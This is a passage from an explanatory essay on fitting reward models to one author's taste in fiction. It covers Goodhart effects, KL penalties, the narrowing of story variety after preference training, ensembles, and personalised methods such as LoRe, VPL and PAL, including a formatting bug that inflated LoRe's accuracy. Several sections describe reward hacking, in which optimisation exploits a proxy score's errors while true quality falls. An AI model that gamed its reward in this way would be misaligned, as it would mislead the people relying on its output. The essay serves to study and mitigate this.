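The freak scores are a crude version of a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more common than under the bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty may give no protection when scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose a text with a score of 1,000 has an original probability of one in a million. Raising that to one in a thousand adds about 1 point to the average score, and the KL divergence is only about 0.006. If the score is a million and the original probability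 is one in a trillion, raising the probability to one in a million adds the same point at a divergence of about 0.00001. The average score can therefore rise without limit while the penalty barely increases and nearly every text stays as it was, so the author gets no benefit.

If the errors have light tails and are independent of the true value, relaxing the KL penalty instead raises true value without limit, provided that true value has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Writing the best one they found 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 for a gain of less than 0.03 points. So this failure seems unlikely with ordinary reward models, though the models they tested were small.

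Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence is the less plausible assumption, and it looks especially doubtful for the gap between raters and author. If the withheld reunion disappoints raters because it works, the score differs most from the author's value on the drafts that succeed.

### Less variety

Steering also changes which drafts an author sees. In the worked example of the KL-penalised optimum, the probability of the withheld reunion fell from 40% to 4%, so the chance that at least one of four drafts uses it fell from 87% to 15%.

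In an early experiment on how this affects people's writing, *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) had 38 hired writers produce 300 short argumentative essays, a third of them alone, a third with suggestions from GPT-3, and a third with suggestions from a version of InstructGPT. The writers accepted about 70% of suggestions from either model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between the main points of essays on the same topic was 0.1536 for solo essays, 0.1578 with GPT-3 and 0.1660 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT was statistically significant. It came from the text the model contributed, and the writers' own sentences remained as varied as before. The effect is small, and both models are long out of date.

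More recent estimates of the effect on the models themselves are larger. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites work by Yang and Holtzman, who estimated that the number of plausible next steps in a text falls from about 12 in a base model to about 1.2 after such training. If those figures held at every step, the number of plausible ten-step continuations would fall from about 62 billion to about 6.

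*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the stage of training at which fiction loses its range. The researchers used four versions of OLMo 32B, an open model: the base model, and the model after training on example answers, after direct preference optimisation, and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each version continued the openings of human stories, including 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, and the researchers compared these continuations with what the human authors wrote next.

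Five continuations of the same opening show most directly what an author would have to choose from. Training on examples cut the variation between them to 83% of the base model's. After the preference stage it was around 40%, and the last stage changed little. Jumps from topic to topic also became more even, so the stories had fewer long pauses on one subject and fewer abrupt turns. Emotion changed too, as shown by the share of sentences that a classifier put in each group for the *New Yorker* stories:

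| | Human authors | Base model | After all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

Warmth and sadness stayed fairly steady once the model had trained on examples. Conflict and surprise fell the most, and a story about estranged sisters depends largely on them.

Li and colleagues argue that training calms a model's text more than a good editor would calm an overwrought draft. The trained model overshoots the human level, and its text differs most from stories in *The New Yorker*, which have had good editors. They measured the text but did not ask readers whether it felt flat. They also couldn't separate the effect of the preference labels from other features of the training data, so the drop at the preference stage suggests but doesn't show that raters' tastes caused it.

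In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, to write a story, 20,000 times in all. A lighthouse appears in 51.2% of the stories and a character called Elias in 26.5%, and 88.3% contain at least one of the same 11 words, which are rare in published fiction. In the open training data of one of the models, these words occur in 3.0% of the stories used as example answers, 8.0% of the preferred stories in preference pairs, and 10.9% of the stories used for reinforcement learning.

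The words are more common in the later stages, but still far too rare to explain half the output. Hamilton and Mimno leave the cause open, but steering by a score could produce such a jump. By the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, a kind of story with an original probability of 4% rises to 46% if it scores higher than the rest by three times β. Hamilton and Mimno's prompts said almost nothing beyond "write a story", whereas an author with a draft and two sisters gives a model much more information.

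Vocabulary drifts in the same way. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) identified 814 words that a preference-trained Llama model uses significantly more than its base version when writing scientific abstracts. The preference-trained model also uses 813 of them more than human scientists do.

### Remedies

The KL penalty is the usual defence. When Gao and colleagues varied its size, the gold score depended only on how far the language model had moved. The penalty therefore worked like stopping the training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Either way, the developer has to decide how far to let the model move, and the proxy score doesn't show where to stop because it keeps rising after the gold score has started to fall.

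*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point where further optimization starts to lower the true reward. For best-of-n and similar methods, the paper shows that the true reward has a single peak under certain conditions, so a developer can search for the best n without trying every value. But the search needs some measure of true reward. If the concern is the gap between the score and the raters' judgments, new ratings are enough. If it is the gap between the raters' judgments and the author's intentions, the author would have to judge samples at several values of n, and she would probably read enough drafts in the process to choose one without the search.

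Ensembles replace one reward model with several. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three ways to combine their scores: take the average, take the lowest, or take the average minus a multiple of the variance, which measures how much the scores differ. Suppose three reward models give the story with three epilogues scores of 3, 3 and −1.5, and each gives a plainer version a score of 1. The story with epilogues has the higher average, 1.5 to 1. The plainer version ranks higher under the other two methods, by 1 to −1.5 using the lowest score and by 1 to −0.75 using the average minus half the variance.

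This works only where the models disagree. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), cautious rules of this kind can greatly reduce overoptimisation, especially when the labels are noisy. Ensembles work better if their members differ from the first stage of training onward, not just in the last, but all members still share some faults, including a bias towards the raters' taste. If all three models were trained on ratings from people who want a reunion, all three will give a lower score to a text that withholds it, and no rule for combining the scores can correct this. A penalty for disagreement may even hurt an author with unusual aims, since reward models are likely to disagree most about texts unlike any in their training data.

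*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies similar pessimism to best-of-n. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the cautious version kept improving. Caution about an unfamiliar solution does little harm in mathematics if a familiar one is correct, but in fiction it could reject an unfamiliar ending that the story needs.

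Developers can also collect new ratings as the language model changes, so that the reward model learns about the texts it now has to score. Gao and colleagues calculate from their formula for reinforcement learning that splitting the training into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, would add βd log k to the final gold score if the formula's coefficients stay the same. At a given distance, four rounds would add twice as much as two. The new ratings would still reflect the raters' judgments, which may differ from the author's intentions.

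Methods for restoring variety do more for an author with an unpopular aim. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several. Verbalized Sampling prompts a model for several different responses along with their probabilities, DivPO keeps rare but good responses when selecting training data, and other methods reward novelty directly. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), a base model and its trained version write a text together. Their long stories had more varied turning points and emotional intensity than those the trained model wrote alone, at comparable quality. A wider range of drafts makes it more likely that one withholds the reunion. But if the system shows her only the highest-scoring draft, she may never see that one.

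## How can a reward model be fitted to one person?

The most direct way to fit a reward model to an author is to train it only on her own ratings. This removes the rater–author gap for texts like the ones she has judged. The score–rater gap remains and is likely to be large, because one person can make only a limited number of comparisons.

### One person, every rating

Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, without writing a formula for a backflip. Someone watched pairs of short clips and picked the one in each pair that looked more like a backflip. A reward model learned to predict these picks, and the robot learned to get high scores from it.

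In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, Gwern Branwen tried the same approach on music and poetry, with himself as the only rater. He started from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and for the music he used a version trained on tunes in ABC notation, which writes notes as letters. Between November 2019 and January 2020 he went through 23 rounds of generating samples, rating them and retraining, and gave about 7,400 ratings.

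The tuned samples seemed less repetitive, and the method seemed to work better for music than for poetry. But in blind comparisons, Branwen preferred the tuned samples only 93 times out of 210 (44%, though his page gives 46%). If tuning had made no difference, a result at least this far from half would occur about 11% of the time, so the test doesn't show that tuning made the samples worse, but it does make a large improvement very unlikely.

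Branwen suspects that he had too few ratings, since some tasks in OpenAI's earlier experiments needed up to 60,000. He also mentions badly chosen training settings and comparing samples with different openings. His reward model seemed to predict poorly, and training easily produced samples that it scored too highly. A rule in OpenAI's code also caused a bug by giving a fixed score of −1 to any sample without a full stop near the beginning. Most ABC tunes have no full stops, so tunes got −1 regardless of what Branwen thought of them until he removed the rule.

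He proposes fitting the reward model directly to a ranking of all the samples, and replacing reinforcement learning with a procedure that adjusts a text step by step to raise its score. Fitting a ranking might extract more information from each rating. The step-by-step procedure looks riskier, because it would probably find the reward model's mistakes even faster than reinforcement learning does.

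For a backflip, 900 comparisons were enough because it is a single behaviour that a viewer can recognise in a short clip. Branwen's reward model for music had to score whole tunes of up to 256 tokens, and 7,400 comparisons were not enough. The passages in the OpenAI experiment he adapted were only 24 tokens long. An author's taste in fiction is probably closer to music than to a backflip.

Reading time is also an obstacle. At 250 words a minute, comparing two 1,500-word drafts takes 12 minutes, so 900 comparisons would take 180 hours and 7,400 would take nearly 1,500. Comparing 100-word paragraphs instead would reduce the time for 900 comparisons to 12 hours, but the reward model would learn nothing about endings.

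### An evaluator trained while writing

Authors already make many choices between passages while writing, and MiniHF, an open-source tool, is designed to use those choices. The software site Starlog describes a web interface in which a draft can branch into several continuations. The writer's curated text becomes training data for two models, a generator that writes text and an evaluator that scores it. Both are LoRAs, small sets of added parameters that a user can train without changing the much larger underlying model.

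The tool then uses the evaluator in a search algorithm called Weave, a form of Monte Carlo tree search. Weave builds a tree of possible continuations and mostly extends the branches that have scored well so far, while still trying some others. This is the branch-by-branch steering described earlier, except that the writer can train the scoring model.

The ready-made evaluator, *minihf_evaluator_mistral_7b_v0.1*, is a version of Mistral 7B tuned on 100,000 examples from two general collections of instructions and answers, so it reflects no particular writer's judgement. It can still be useful without further training. Its example prompt is a yes-or-no question ("Does 2 + 2 = 4?"), and a model that answers such questions can score a passage by the probability it gives to "yes". The writer of the sisters' story could ask it whether the sisters stay apart. To get scores that reflect her ear for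 dialogue, she would need to train it on her own examples, and she would again face a shortage of ratings.

### Shared directions and personal weights

Most research on personalised reward models, whose scores depend on the person they represent, tries to reduce this shortage by learning from many people at once. The idea is that a model can learn to measure certain qualities from everyone's choices, even though people differ in how much they value them. A new person then only has to make enough choices to show how much each quality matters to her.

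LoRe (Bose and colleagues, 2025), PReF (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) and methods based on "reward features" all follow this design. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, write the score as

score = e(x, y) V w

Here e(x, y) is a list of numbers that a model computes when it reads the prompt x and the text y. Eldagla and colleagues use 4,096 numbers from an existing reward model, which they leave unchanged. V is a table with 4,096 rows and K columns. Each column is a direction, and multiplying e(x, y) by V gives K numbers that measure how far the text goes in each direction. The person's weights w determine how much each of these K numbers adds to her score. Everyone shares V, and only w differs between people.

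The developer trains the model by adjusting V and everyone's weights together, using the Bradley-Terry loss on each person's own choices. For a new person, the developer freezes V and fits only her weights, w. With eight directions, this means estimating eight numbers from her choices instead of the 4,096 needed without V.

Suppose there are just two directions, plainness and warmth, and the author makes three choices between drafts.

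| How the drafts differ | Her choice | What it implies about her weights |
|---|---|---|
| One is warmer by 1 and equally plain | The cooler draft | Warmth has a negative weight |
| One is plainer by 2 and warmer by 1 | The plainer, warmer draft | Plainness has more than half the strength of her dislike of warmth |
| One is plainer by 1 and warmer by 1 | The other draft | Plainness has less than the full strength of that dislike |

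If her choices contain no mistakes, her weight on plainness is between 0.5 and 1 times the size of her negative weight on warmth. Her two weights can be drawn as an arrow on a plane, and her choices have narrowed its possible directions from the full 360 degrees to a range of about 18 degrees.

This is already enough to predict many choices she hasn't made. For example, she would accept a draft that is plainer by 3 and warmer by 1, and reject one that is plainer by 1 and warmer by 2. It isn't enough to predict whether she would accept one that is plainer by 3 and warmer by 2, so this would be a good pair to show her next. Her answer would show whether the ratio is above or below two-thirds.

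The Bradley-Terry formula allows for mistakes in real choices, but three choices are too few to settle how large the weights should be. Any weights in the 18-degree range fit all three choices, and multiplying those weights by ten raises the probability the formula gives each choice, so the loss keeps falling as the weights grow. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving the weights away from a starting point.

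The starting point affects the result. Suppose the average reader has a weight of 0.2 on plainness and 0.5 on warmth, and the penalty is half the squared distance from the starting point. The author now compares the withheld reunion with the warm one. The withheld one is plainer by 1 and less warm by 3.

| Weights | Plainness | Warmth | Predicted chance that she picks the withheld reunion |
|---|---|---|---|
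| Average reader | 0.20 | 0.50 | 21% |
| Her three choices, starting from zero | 0.37 | −0.45 | 85% |
| Her three choices, starting from the average reader | 0.37 | −0.15 | 70% |

Starting from the average reader usually helps, because most people are closer to the average than to zero. This author is an exception, and three choices move the estimate only part of the way toward her preferences. The starting point matters less as she makes more choices.

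Eldagla and colleagues make the starting point explicit by splitting each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation, with a separate penalty on each. Setting every deviation to zero leaves a single pooled reward model, so the developer can measure how much accuracy the personal part adds. In the paper's tests on real people, the personal part added almost no accuracy.

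### Representing opposite tastes

LoRe requires each person's weights to be zero or positive and to add up to 1. This makes them easy to read as shares, but it limits whose taste the model can represent.

Take a model with one direction, warmth, in which the warm reunion measures 2 and the withheld reunion −1. For a reader with a weight of 1, the scores are 2 and −1. For a reader with a weight of 0.1, they are 0.2 and −0.1. Any positive weight puts the warm reunion first, and a weight of zero gives a tie. A reader who prefers the withheld reunion needs a negative weight, which turns −1 into a positive score and 2 into a negative one. (With one direction, LoRe's rule that weights add up to 1 is stricter still, since it gives everybody a weight of exactly 1.)

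Adding the opposite direction, coldness, lets the model represent a reader who dislikes warmth without using negative weights. Weights of 0.2 on warmth and 0.8 on coldness give the same scores as a weight of −0.6 on warmth alone. This requires an extra direction for every quality that some people seek and others avoid, and training has to find both directions in each pair.

Eldagla and colleagues confirmed this with 60 artificial people whose preferences they had set. On average, any two of these people disagreed on 37% of the pairs. With one direction, LoRe correctly predicted 50.9% of held-out choices, about the same as chance, while their own method, which allows negative weights, reached 89.0%. With two directions, LoRe reached 88.8%.

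Complete reversals seem to be rare among real raters. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted a single direction to Community Alignment, it was reversed in only 13 of 1,000 fits (200 people, five runs each). But their penalty pulls everybody towards the shared direction, so a mild reversal could easily disappear. A single direction also can't represent people who agree about most qualities but disagree sharply about one.

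### What the weights don't identify

The directions in a trained model aren't labeled "plainness" or "warmth", and the data often can't determine what each one represents. Suppose a developer replaces the two directions in the example with their sum and their difference (plainness minus warmth). The author's weights of 0.37 on plainness and −0.45 on warmth become −0.04 on the sum and 0.41 on the difference. Every text still gets the same score, so no choice the author makes could be evidence for one version over the other.

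Statisticians say that such weights are not identifiable. One can mix the K directions in any reversible way without changing the scores, as long as one undoes the mixing in everybody's weights. A reader of the first version would conclude that the author dislikes warmth, and a reader of the second that she hardly cares about the sum. Both versions describe the same scores correctly, but a weight has meaning only in relation to its direction.

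Eldagla and colleagues accept this as a drawback of allowing negative weights. They interpret only the product of V and w, which gives a person's overall direction among the 4,096 numbers and stays the same under any mixing. An author who wanted to check what a system had learned about her would likewise learn more from how it ranks some drafts than from a list of weights.

### Uncertainty about a new person

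After three choices, a model could still be quite wrong about the author. A single set of weights doesn't show this, because it has the same form whether the model was fitted to three choices or three hundred.

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, represents a person by a latent variable, a short list of numbers that the model has to infer. An encoder network reads some of her choices and outputs a normal distribution over the variable's possible values. The reward model takes a value drawn from this distribution as an extra input when it scores a text. Developers train the system to predict her other choices and penalise it for moving her distribution too far from a standard one.

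Because the latent variable is an input to the reward model, it can change the score in more complicated ways than a fixed weight can. The model could learn, for example, that some readers like warmth only in comic scenes. A known weakness is posterior collapse, in which the model ignores the latent variable. This can happen when each person has made only a few choices, because ignoring the variable may then reduce accuracy only slightly and avoids the whole penalty. Everybody then gets nearly the same distribution, and the personalised reward model behaves like a pooled one.

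Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, combine a distribution for each person with shared directions. Their encoder turns each of the person's choices into a normal distribution, then combines these into one distribution for the person. Its centre is the average of the choices' centres, weighted by precision (1 divided by the variance), and its variance is 1 divided by the total precision.

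Suppose that, on a scale from cold (negative) to warm (positive), one choice suggests −1 with a variance of 0.5 and another suggests 0 with a variance of 2. Their precisions are 2 and 0.5, so the author's centre is −0.8 and her variance is 0.4. The clearer choice counts for more, and the combined variance is smaller than either of the original two.

The next step compares her distribution with those of K shared styles, using a distance that adds the squared differences between the centres and between the spreads. Closer styles get larger weights. If a cold style is centred at −1 and a warm one at +1, both with the same spread, and the author is centred at −0.8, the cold style gets about 96% of the weight at a typical setting of the formula. Her score for a text is the weighted average of the styles' scores for it. Fitting a new person therefore takes only one pass through the encoder, whereas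 LoRe and PReF have to run an optimisation to find her weights.

Lee and colleagues want the model's estimate to be less certain for an author whose choices conflict than for one whose choices agree. Their variance formula doesn't do this by itself. Two choices centred on −1, each with a variance of 0.5, give a combined variance of 0.25. One choice centred on −1 and another on +1, with the same variances, also give 0.25, because the formula doesn't depend on how far apart the centres are. The conflicting choices do move the author's centre to 0, halfway between the styles, which spreads her weights evenly.

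Spread-out weights then matter in training. Suppose the author's weights are 70% on the cold style and 30% on the warm one, and a pair of endings has a score gap of 2 under the cold style and −2 under the warm one. The average gap is 0.8, which the Bradley-Terry formula turns into a 69% chance that she picks the cold ending. Lee and colleagues first divide the gap by

√(1 + π × variance / 8)

where the variance measures how much the styles' gaps differ, here 3.36. This lowers the gap to 0.53 and the prediction to 63%. Pairs on which a person's styles disagree therefore pull less on the model during training.

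The correction shrinks the gap but can't change its sign. After training, the method still gives each text one number, the plain weighted average. So best-of-n would choose the top-scoring draft whether the model had a lot of data on the author or very little. A writing tool could use the uncertainty better by asking the author to compare two more drafts whenever the weights are spread out.

### Ideal points

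If a reward model uses fixed weights on fixed directions, its score for an author who likes warmth keeps rising as the text gets warmer. Writers usually want some warmth, but only up to a point.

PAL, a method that Chen and colleagues described in 2025, can represent an author's preference for some warmth but not too much. It gives each person an ideal point in the space of texts and assumes that they prefer whichever text is closer to it. If the author's ideal warmth is 1, she prefers a draft at 2 to one at 4 and to one at −1. No single weight on warmth could produce both choices, because a positive weight would rank 4 above 2 and a negative weight would rank −1 above 2.

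PAL estimates a person's ideal point from a few choices by treating it as a mixture of shared prototypes. If the prototypes are at −2 and 4, a mixture of two-thirds the first and one-third the second gives an ideal point of 0. Since the shares are positive and add up to 1, no mixture can fall outside the range of the prototypes. PAL would therefore place a writer whose ideal is −5 at −2, however many choices she made. Representing her ideal would require a prototype further out, which training is unlikely to produce unless other people with extreme tastes took part.

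### Examples and descriptions as input

A model can also use a person's choices as part of its input, without being fitted to her. Large language models can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. For a reward model, the prompt would contain pairs of drafts with the author's choices marked, followed by a new pair to judge.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, argue that a person's choices alone are not enough to fit a reward model to that person. They analyse a very simple model that averages the person's choices and converts the average into weights using a fixed rule learned in training. They prove that the model's predictions can remain wrong for some people even with unlimited examples.

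Suppose half of the example pairs differ by 1 in plainness only, and half by 1 in warmth only. A reader with a weight of 1 on plainness and 4 on warmth picks the plainer draft 73% of the time and the warmer draft 98% of the time. The plainer draft therefore leads by 46 percentage points, and the warmer draft by 96. If the fixed rule correctly turns the 46-point lead into a weight of 1, it turns the 96-point lead, which is only about twice as large, into a weight of 2.1 instead of 4.

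Now she has to choose between a draft that is plainer by 3 and one that is warmer by 1. With her real weights, the warmer draft scores 4 and the plainer one 3. The model gives the warmer draft only 2.1 and the plainer one 3, so it wrongly predicts that she will choose the plainer one. More examples of the same kind would not correct this error.

Sun and colleagues suggest adding the time a person takes to choose, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. The author might reject the reunion at once but hesitate over two lines of dialogue. They show that the model can recover the right weights with this extra signal. With long drafts, though, the author spends most of that time reading, and a quick answer may just mean she skimmed.

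The paper's introduction describes adaptation from binary choices as "fundamentally impossible, even with expressive transformer architectures", but the proof covers only a model with one simplified layer and a linear rule. In the example, the choices contain enough information to determine the weight. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, picking the warmer draft 98.2% of the time corresponds to a weight of 4, and a model that could apply the logarithm in that formula would find it. Large language models have many nonlinear layers, so the proof doesn't show that they can't adapt from choices alone.

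SynthesizeMe, which Ryan and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a written description of the person. A language model reads her past choices, proposes reasons for them and checks whether those reasons help predict her choices. It then writes a persona, a short description of her tastes, and selects some informative examples. Both go into the prompt of a language model that acts as the judge. A rubric, a list of criteria with instructions for scoring each, can serve the same purpose, and some methods derive such criteria from a person's own writing.

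An author can read a persona and correct it, which she can't easily do with a list of weights. She may need to correct it if it misinterprets her choices. For example, "prefers emotional closeness" would have been a plausible but wrong explanation when she clicked on the warm reunion for its dialogue. Checking that explanation against her other choices would reveal the mistake only if some of them separated warmth from good dialogue.

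### Who has to be in the training data

Methods that share directions across people depend on who else is in the data, because they can't fit one person's preference for a quality the model didn't learn to measure during training. Kang (2026) asks in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* how varied those other people must be.

People's weights must span the directions that can change which text is best for someone. This means that together the weights must point in enough different ways to reveal an error in any of those directions. People needn't differ about a quality that could never change anybody's top choice.

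If everyone in the training data has the same tastes, some of the model's errors can go uncorrected. Suppose they all give plainness and warmth a weight of 1 each, and the model overrates one draft's plainness by 1 and underrates its warmth by 1. The two errors cancel in everyone's score, so their choices can't reveal them. But the author's weights are 0.37 on plainness and −0.45 on warmth, so the model's score for the author is 0.82 points too high. If half the people in the data gave warmth a weight of −1 instead, the same errors would raise their scores by 2 points, and training would tend to correct the errors.

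Kang measures this with the average squared effect of an error on people's scores. In the example, this average is 0 for the uniform population and 2 for the mixed one. Adding a few people with different weights to the uniform population would raise it, but adding a thousand with the same weights would not.

A learner's regret is the total value people lose because it didn't recommend their best text. When the condition holds, a simple learner that keeps refitting the model and favouring the texts it currently rates highest has regret that stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. When the condition fails, Kang proves that any learner in a broad class has regret that grows at least with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Logarithmic growth has no limit, but it is slow, so regret after a million rounds would be about twice the regret after a thousand.

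These results assume that each person's best text beats her next best by at least some fixed margin, which may not hold for an author torn between two endings. The theorems also assume a fixed group of people who all keep supplying choices. Someone who joins after training, such as an author using a finished product, may need directions that never mattered to the people in that group.

The texts have to vary too. Kang's condition covers only texts that the original language model might write. Even a very diverse group of raters may see only a narrow range of texts, as with the candidate answers in Community Alignment.

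### Does taste carry over from one text to the next?

All of these methods use an author's judgements of some texts to predict her judgements of others, so some part of her taste has to stay the same. The methods differ in which part.

| Method | What stays the same across texts | How her taste can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained only on her ratings | The whole scoring function | It can depend on the prompt, if she has rated enough texts for different prompts |
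| Shared directions (LoRe, PReF, reward features) | Her weights | Only in ways the shared directions already measure |
| Shared styles with uncertainty (Lee and colleagues) | Her distribution, and so her weights | Only in ways the shared styles already measure |
| Latent variable (VPL) | Her distribution over the latent variable | The reward model can use the same value differently for different prompts |
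| Prototypes (PAL) | Her ideal point | Only if the space of texts already reflects the prompt |
| Examples in the input | The taste behind the examples | The author or the system can choose different examples for each project |
| Persona or rubric | The description | The judge can interpret it in the light of the prompt |

Suppose the author is writing a wedding speech in the same week as the sisters' story. Her weight on warmth is 1 for the speech and −1 for the story. She has compared the same number of pairs of drafts for each project and picked one from each pair, and the two drafts in a pair always differ by 1 in warmth. The single weight that best fits all her choices is 0, so the model predicts them at chance. But someone who knew which project the drafts belonged to could predict her choices correctly 73% of the time.

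Shared directions could handle this if one of them measured something like "warmth in a speech but not in a tragedy". That is possible in principle, because e(x, y) depends on the prompt as well as the text, but training would produce such a direction only if it helped explain many people's choices. A more practical solution is to treat the author as two people, one for each project. The model then has only half of her choices to learn from for each project, and it has to learn her distaste for adverbs twice, even though it may well be the same in both.

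Her taste can also change within one project, as her aim develops during drafting. Old examples in a prompt are easy to replace, but fitted weights average her old choices with her new ones unless the developer discounts the old ones. Discarding old choices, however, leaves fewer to learn from. When the author has just decided that the sisters must not meet, she may have made only one choice that reflects this decision.

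## Do personalised reward models predict one person better than pooled ones?

An author has to spend time rating texts before a reward model can be fitted to her, so fitting one is only worthwhile if it predicts her choices better than a pooled model, which needs none of her ratings. Researchers usually compare the two by held-out pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs kept out of training on which a model picks the text the person preferred. In tests on real people's choices, the gains from personalising have so far ranged from nothing to a few percentage points.

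### What the first papers claimed

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) claimed that their method, *LoRe*, predicts more accurately than earlier methods and works better for people not in the training data. They argued that VPL and PAL need a lot of data from each person and adapt poorly to new people. Lee and colleagues later argued that LoRe also estimates people's weights poorly when data is scarce, and claimed the best results for their own method.

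Many of the tests behind such claims use simulated people. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates a new method on three widely used simulated-user benchmarks. Two of them, UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, come from the VPL paper and simulate users who care about different qualities of an answer. In the third, PersonalLLM, each user is a different combination of existing reward models. LoRe also represents a person as a combination of scores, so testing it on PersonalLLM doesn't show whether real people's preferences fit that form.

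Lee and colleagues tested several methods on PersonalLLM and on two sets of real choices, one between chat answers (PRISM) and one between summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR). They trained every method from the same small, 0.6-billion-parameter language model. The figures average results for people who took part in training and people who did not.

| Method | PRISM | TL;DR | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
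| Pooled | 60.1% | 60.9% | 90.4% |
| VPL | 59.2% | 57.7% | 86.6% |
| PAL | 60.8% | 61.2% | 89.0% |
| LoRe | 60.0% | 61.7% | 89.0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 61.8% | 62.9% | 95.3% |

The three older methods did worse than the pooled model on the simulated people, even though this version of PersonalLLM has the most varied tastes. The pooled model was 90.4% accurate, so these people mostly agree about the test pairs.

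On PRISM, Lee and colleagues' method beat the pooled model by 1.7 points, or one extra correct prediction in about 60. Accuracy varied by only about half a point between training runs, so the gain is probably real. But some of it may come from a better training method rather than from information about the person. When the researchers trained the method without its correction for uncertainty, its accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below the pooled model's. And its lead over PAL for new people was widest, at 1.9 points, when each person had supplied only one comparison, which contains at most one bit of information about that person's taste.

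The method improved calibration more than accuracy. On PRISM, its predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 2.7 points, compared with 8.4 for the pooled model. But a pooled model trained to be less confident might improve in the same way, and the comparison did not include one.

### The formatting error behind LoRe's accuracy

When Eldagla and colleagues used the code released with LoRe, they got a held-out accuracy of about 98%, which is suspiciously high for a prediction of taste. This happened because the code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected one as a list, which put square brackets and quotation marks around the rejected text. A model could pick the preferred response just by checking for brackets. The held-out pairs had the same brackets, so testing on them did not reveal the problem.

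With both texts formatted alike, accuracy fell to about 59%, which only matched the existing reward model that LoRe starts from before personalisation. (The figures appear to be for PRISM, where that reward model scores 59.0%.) The code also used a column of numbers from the wrong layer of the existing reward model as the scoring layer. This second error gave LoRe a wrong reference point in training and a wrong baseline for comparison.

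Eldagla and colleagues write that they traced the inflated accuracies to the formatting error through private correspondence with the LoRe team. The LoRe team does not seem to have published its own account. The corrected figure is still plausible, because Lee and colleagues independently got 60.0% for LoRe on PRISM with a different underlying model.

The correction removes much of the evidence for LoRe but doesn't show that its design can't work. LoRe still beat the pooled model by 0.8 points in Lee and colleagues' test on summaries, but Eldagla and colleagues found that it scored 3 points below the existing reward model on Community Alignment. There, LoRe predicted 99.5% of the choices it had trained on but only 61% of new ones, so it had mostly memorised the training choices.

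### Removing the personal part

Eldagla and colleagues tested their method with and without the personal part of people's weights. They used data from 200 people in Community Alignment who had judged English texts, with a median of 225 preference pairs each, and from 1,029 people in PRISM, with roughly a tenth as much data each. A reward model with 8 billion parameters produced the numbers for each text.

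On Community Alignment, setting the personal part to zero changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, well within the variation between runs. On PRISM, a participant's own weights predicted her choices about as well as the weights of another participant chosen at random.

The training penalty on personal weights might have suppressed real differences, so the researchers repeated the Community Alignment test with weaker and stronger penalties and with none. The personal part made no difference in any of these runs. It also made no difference for the 141 people with at least 200 pairs, or for the 37 with at least 250.

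The test on new people is the relevant one for an author starting to use a finished product. The researchers trained the shared part of the model on 140 people, then fitted personal weights for 60 others. The shared weights alone predicted the newcomers' choices 66.6% of the time. Accuracy was 65.4% with personal weights fitted to five of a newcomer's comparisons, and 66.1% with 50. With so little data, the personal weights mostly fitted noise in the choices.

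The shared part did raise accuracy on Community Alignment, from 64% to 67%, and it helped newcomers about as much as people in the training data. So the gain came from tuning a pooled model on the right group of readers, and tuning it further to the individual added nothing.

### Could the method have missed real differences?

A method that can't detect personal taste would also have shown no gain, so Eldagla and colleagues tested theirs on data with built-in differences in taste. Among the 60 artificial people described earlier, a person's own weights predicted her choices about 40 percentage points better than another person's weights. The researchers also altered the numbers that represented the PRISM texts so that participants fell into two groups with opposite preferences. With 15 pairs per person, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

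These tests show the method finds strong, simple differences. The weakest preference planted in PRISM was half the size of the typical difference between two responses, and each artificial person held either that preference or its exact opposite. The artificial people never judged pairs on which they were nearly indifferent. Real tastes are probably weaker and messier, and Eldagla and colleagues say their results don't rule out such tastes.

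Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it changes only when the personal part reverses a prediction. Suppose the shared scores put the warm reunion ahead by 1 point, and an author's own scores put it ahead by only 0.4. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the shared scores give a 73% chance that she picks it and her own scores give 60%. Both models still predict the warm reunion, so they score the same on accuracy. The difference would matter in reinforcement learning, which uses the size of the gap.

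The study has other limits. The personal weights are linear, so they can easily miss a taste that depends on the kind of text. The researchers tested only one underlying reward model and two datasets, and the paper is a recent preprint that others have had little time to check. The researchers also kept only English texts, which removed about two-thirds of Community Alignment's comparisons and probably much of the disagreement between countries.

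### Answers written to fit one person

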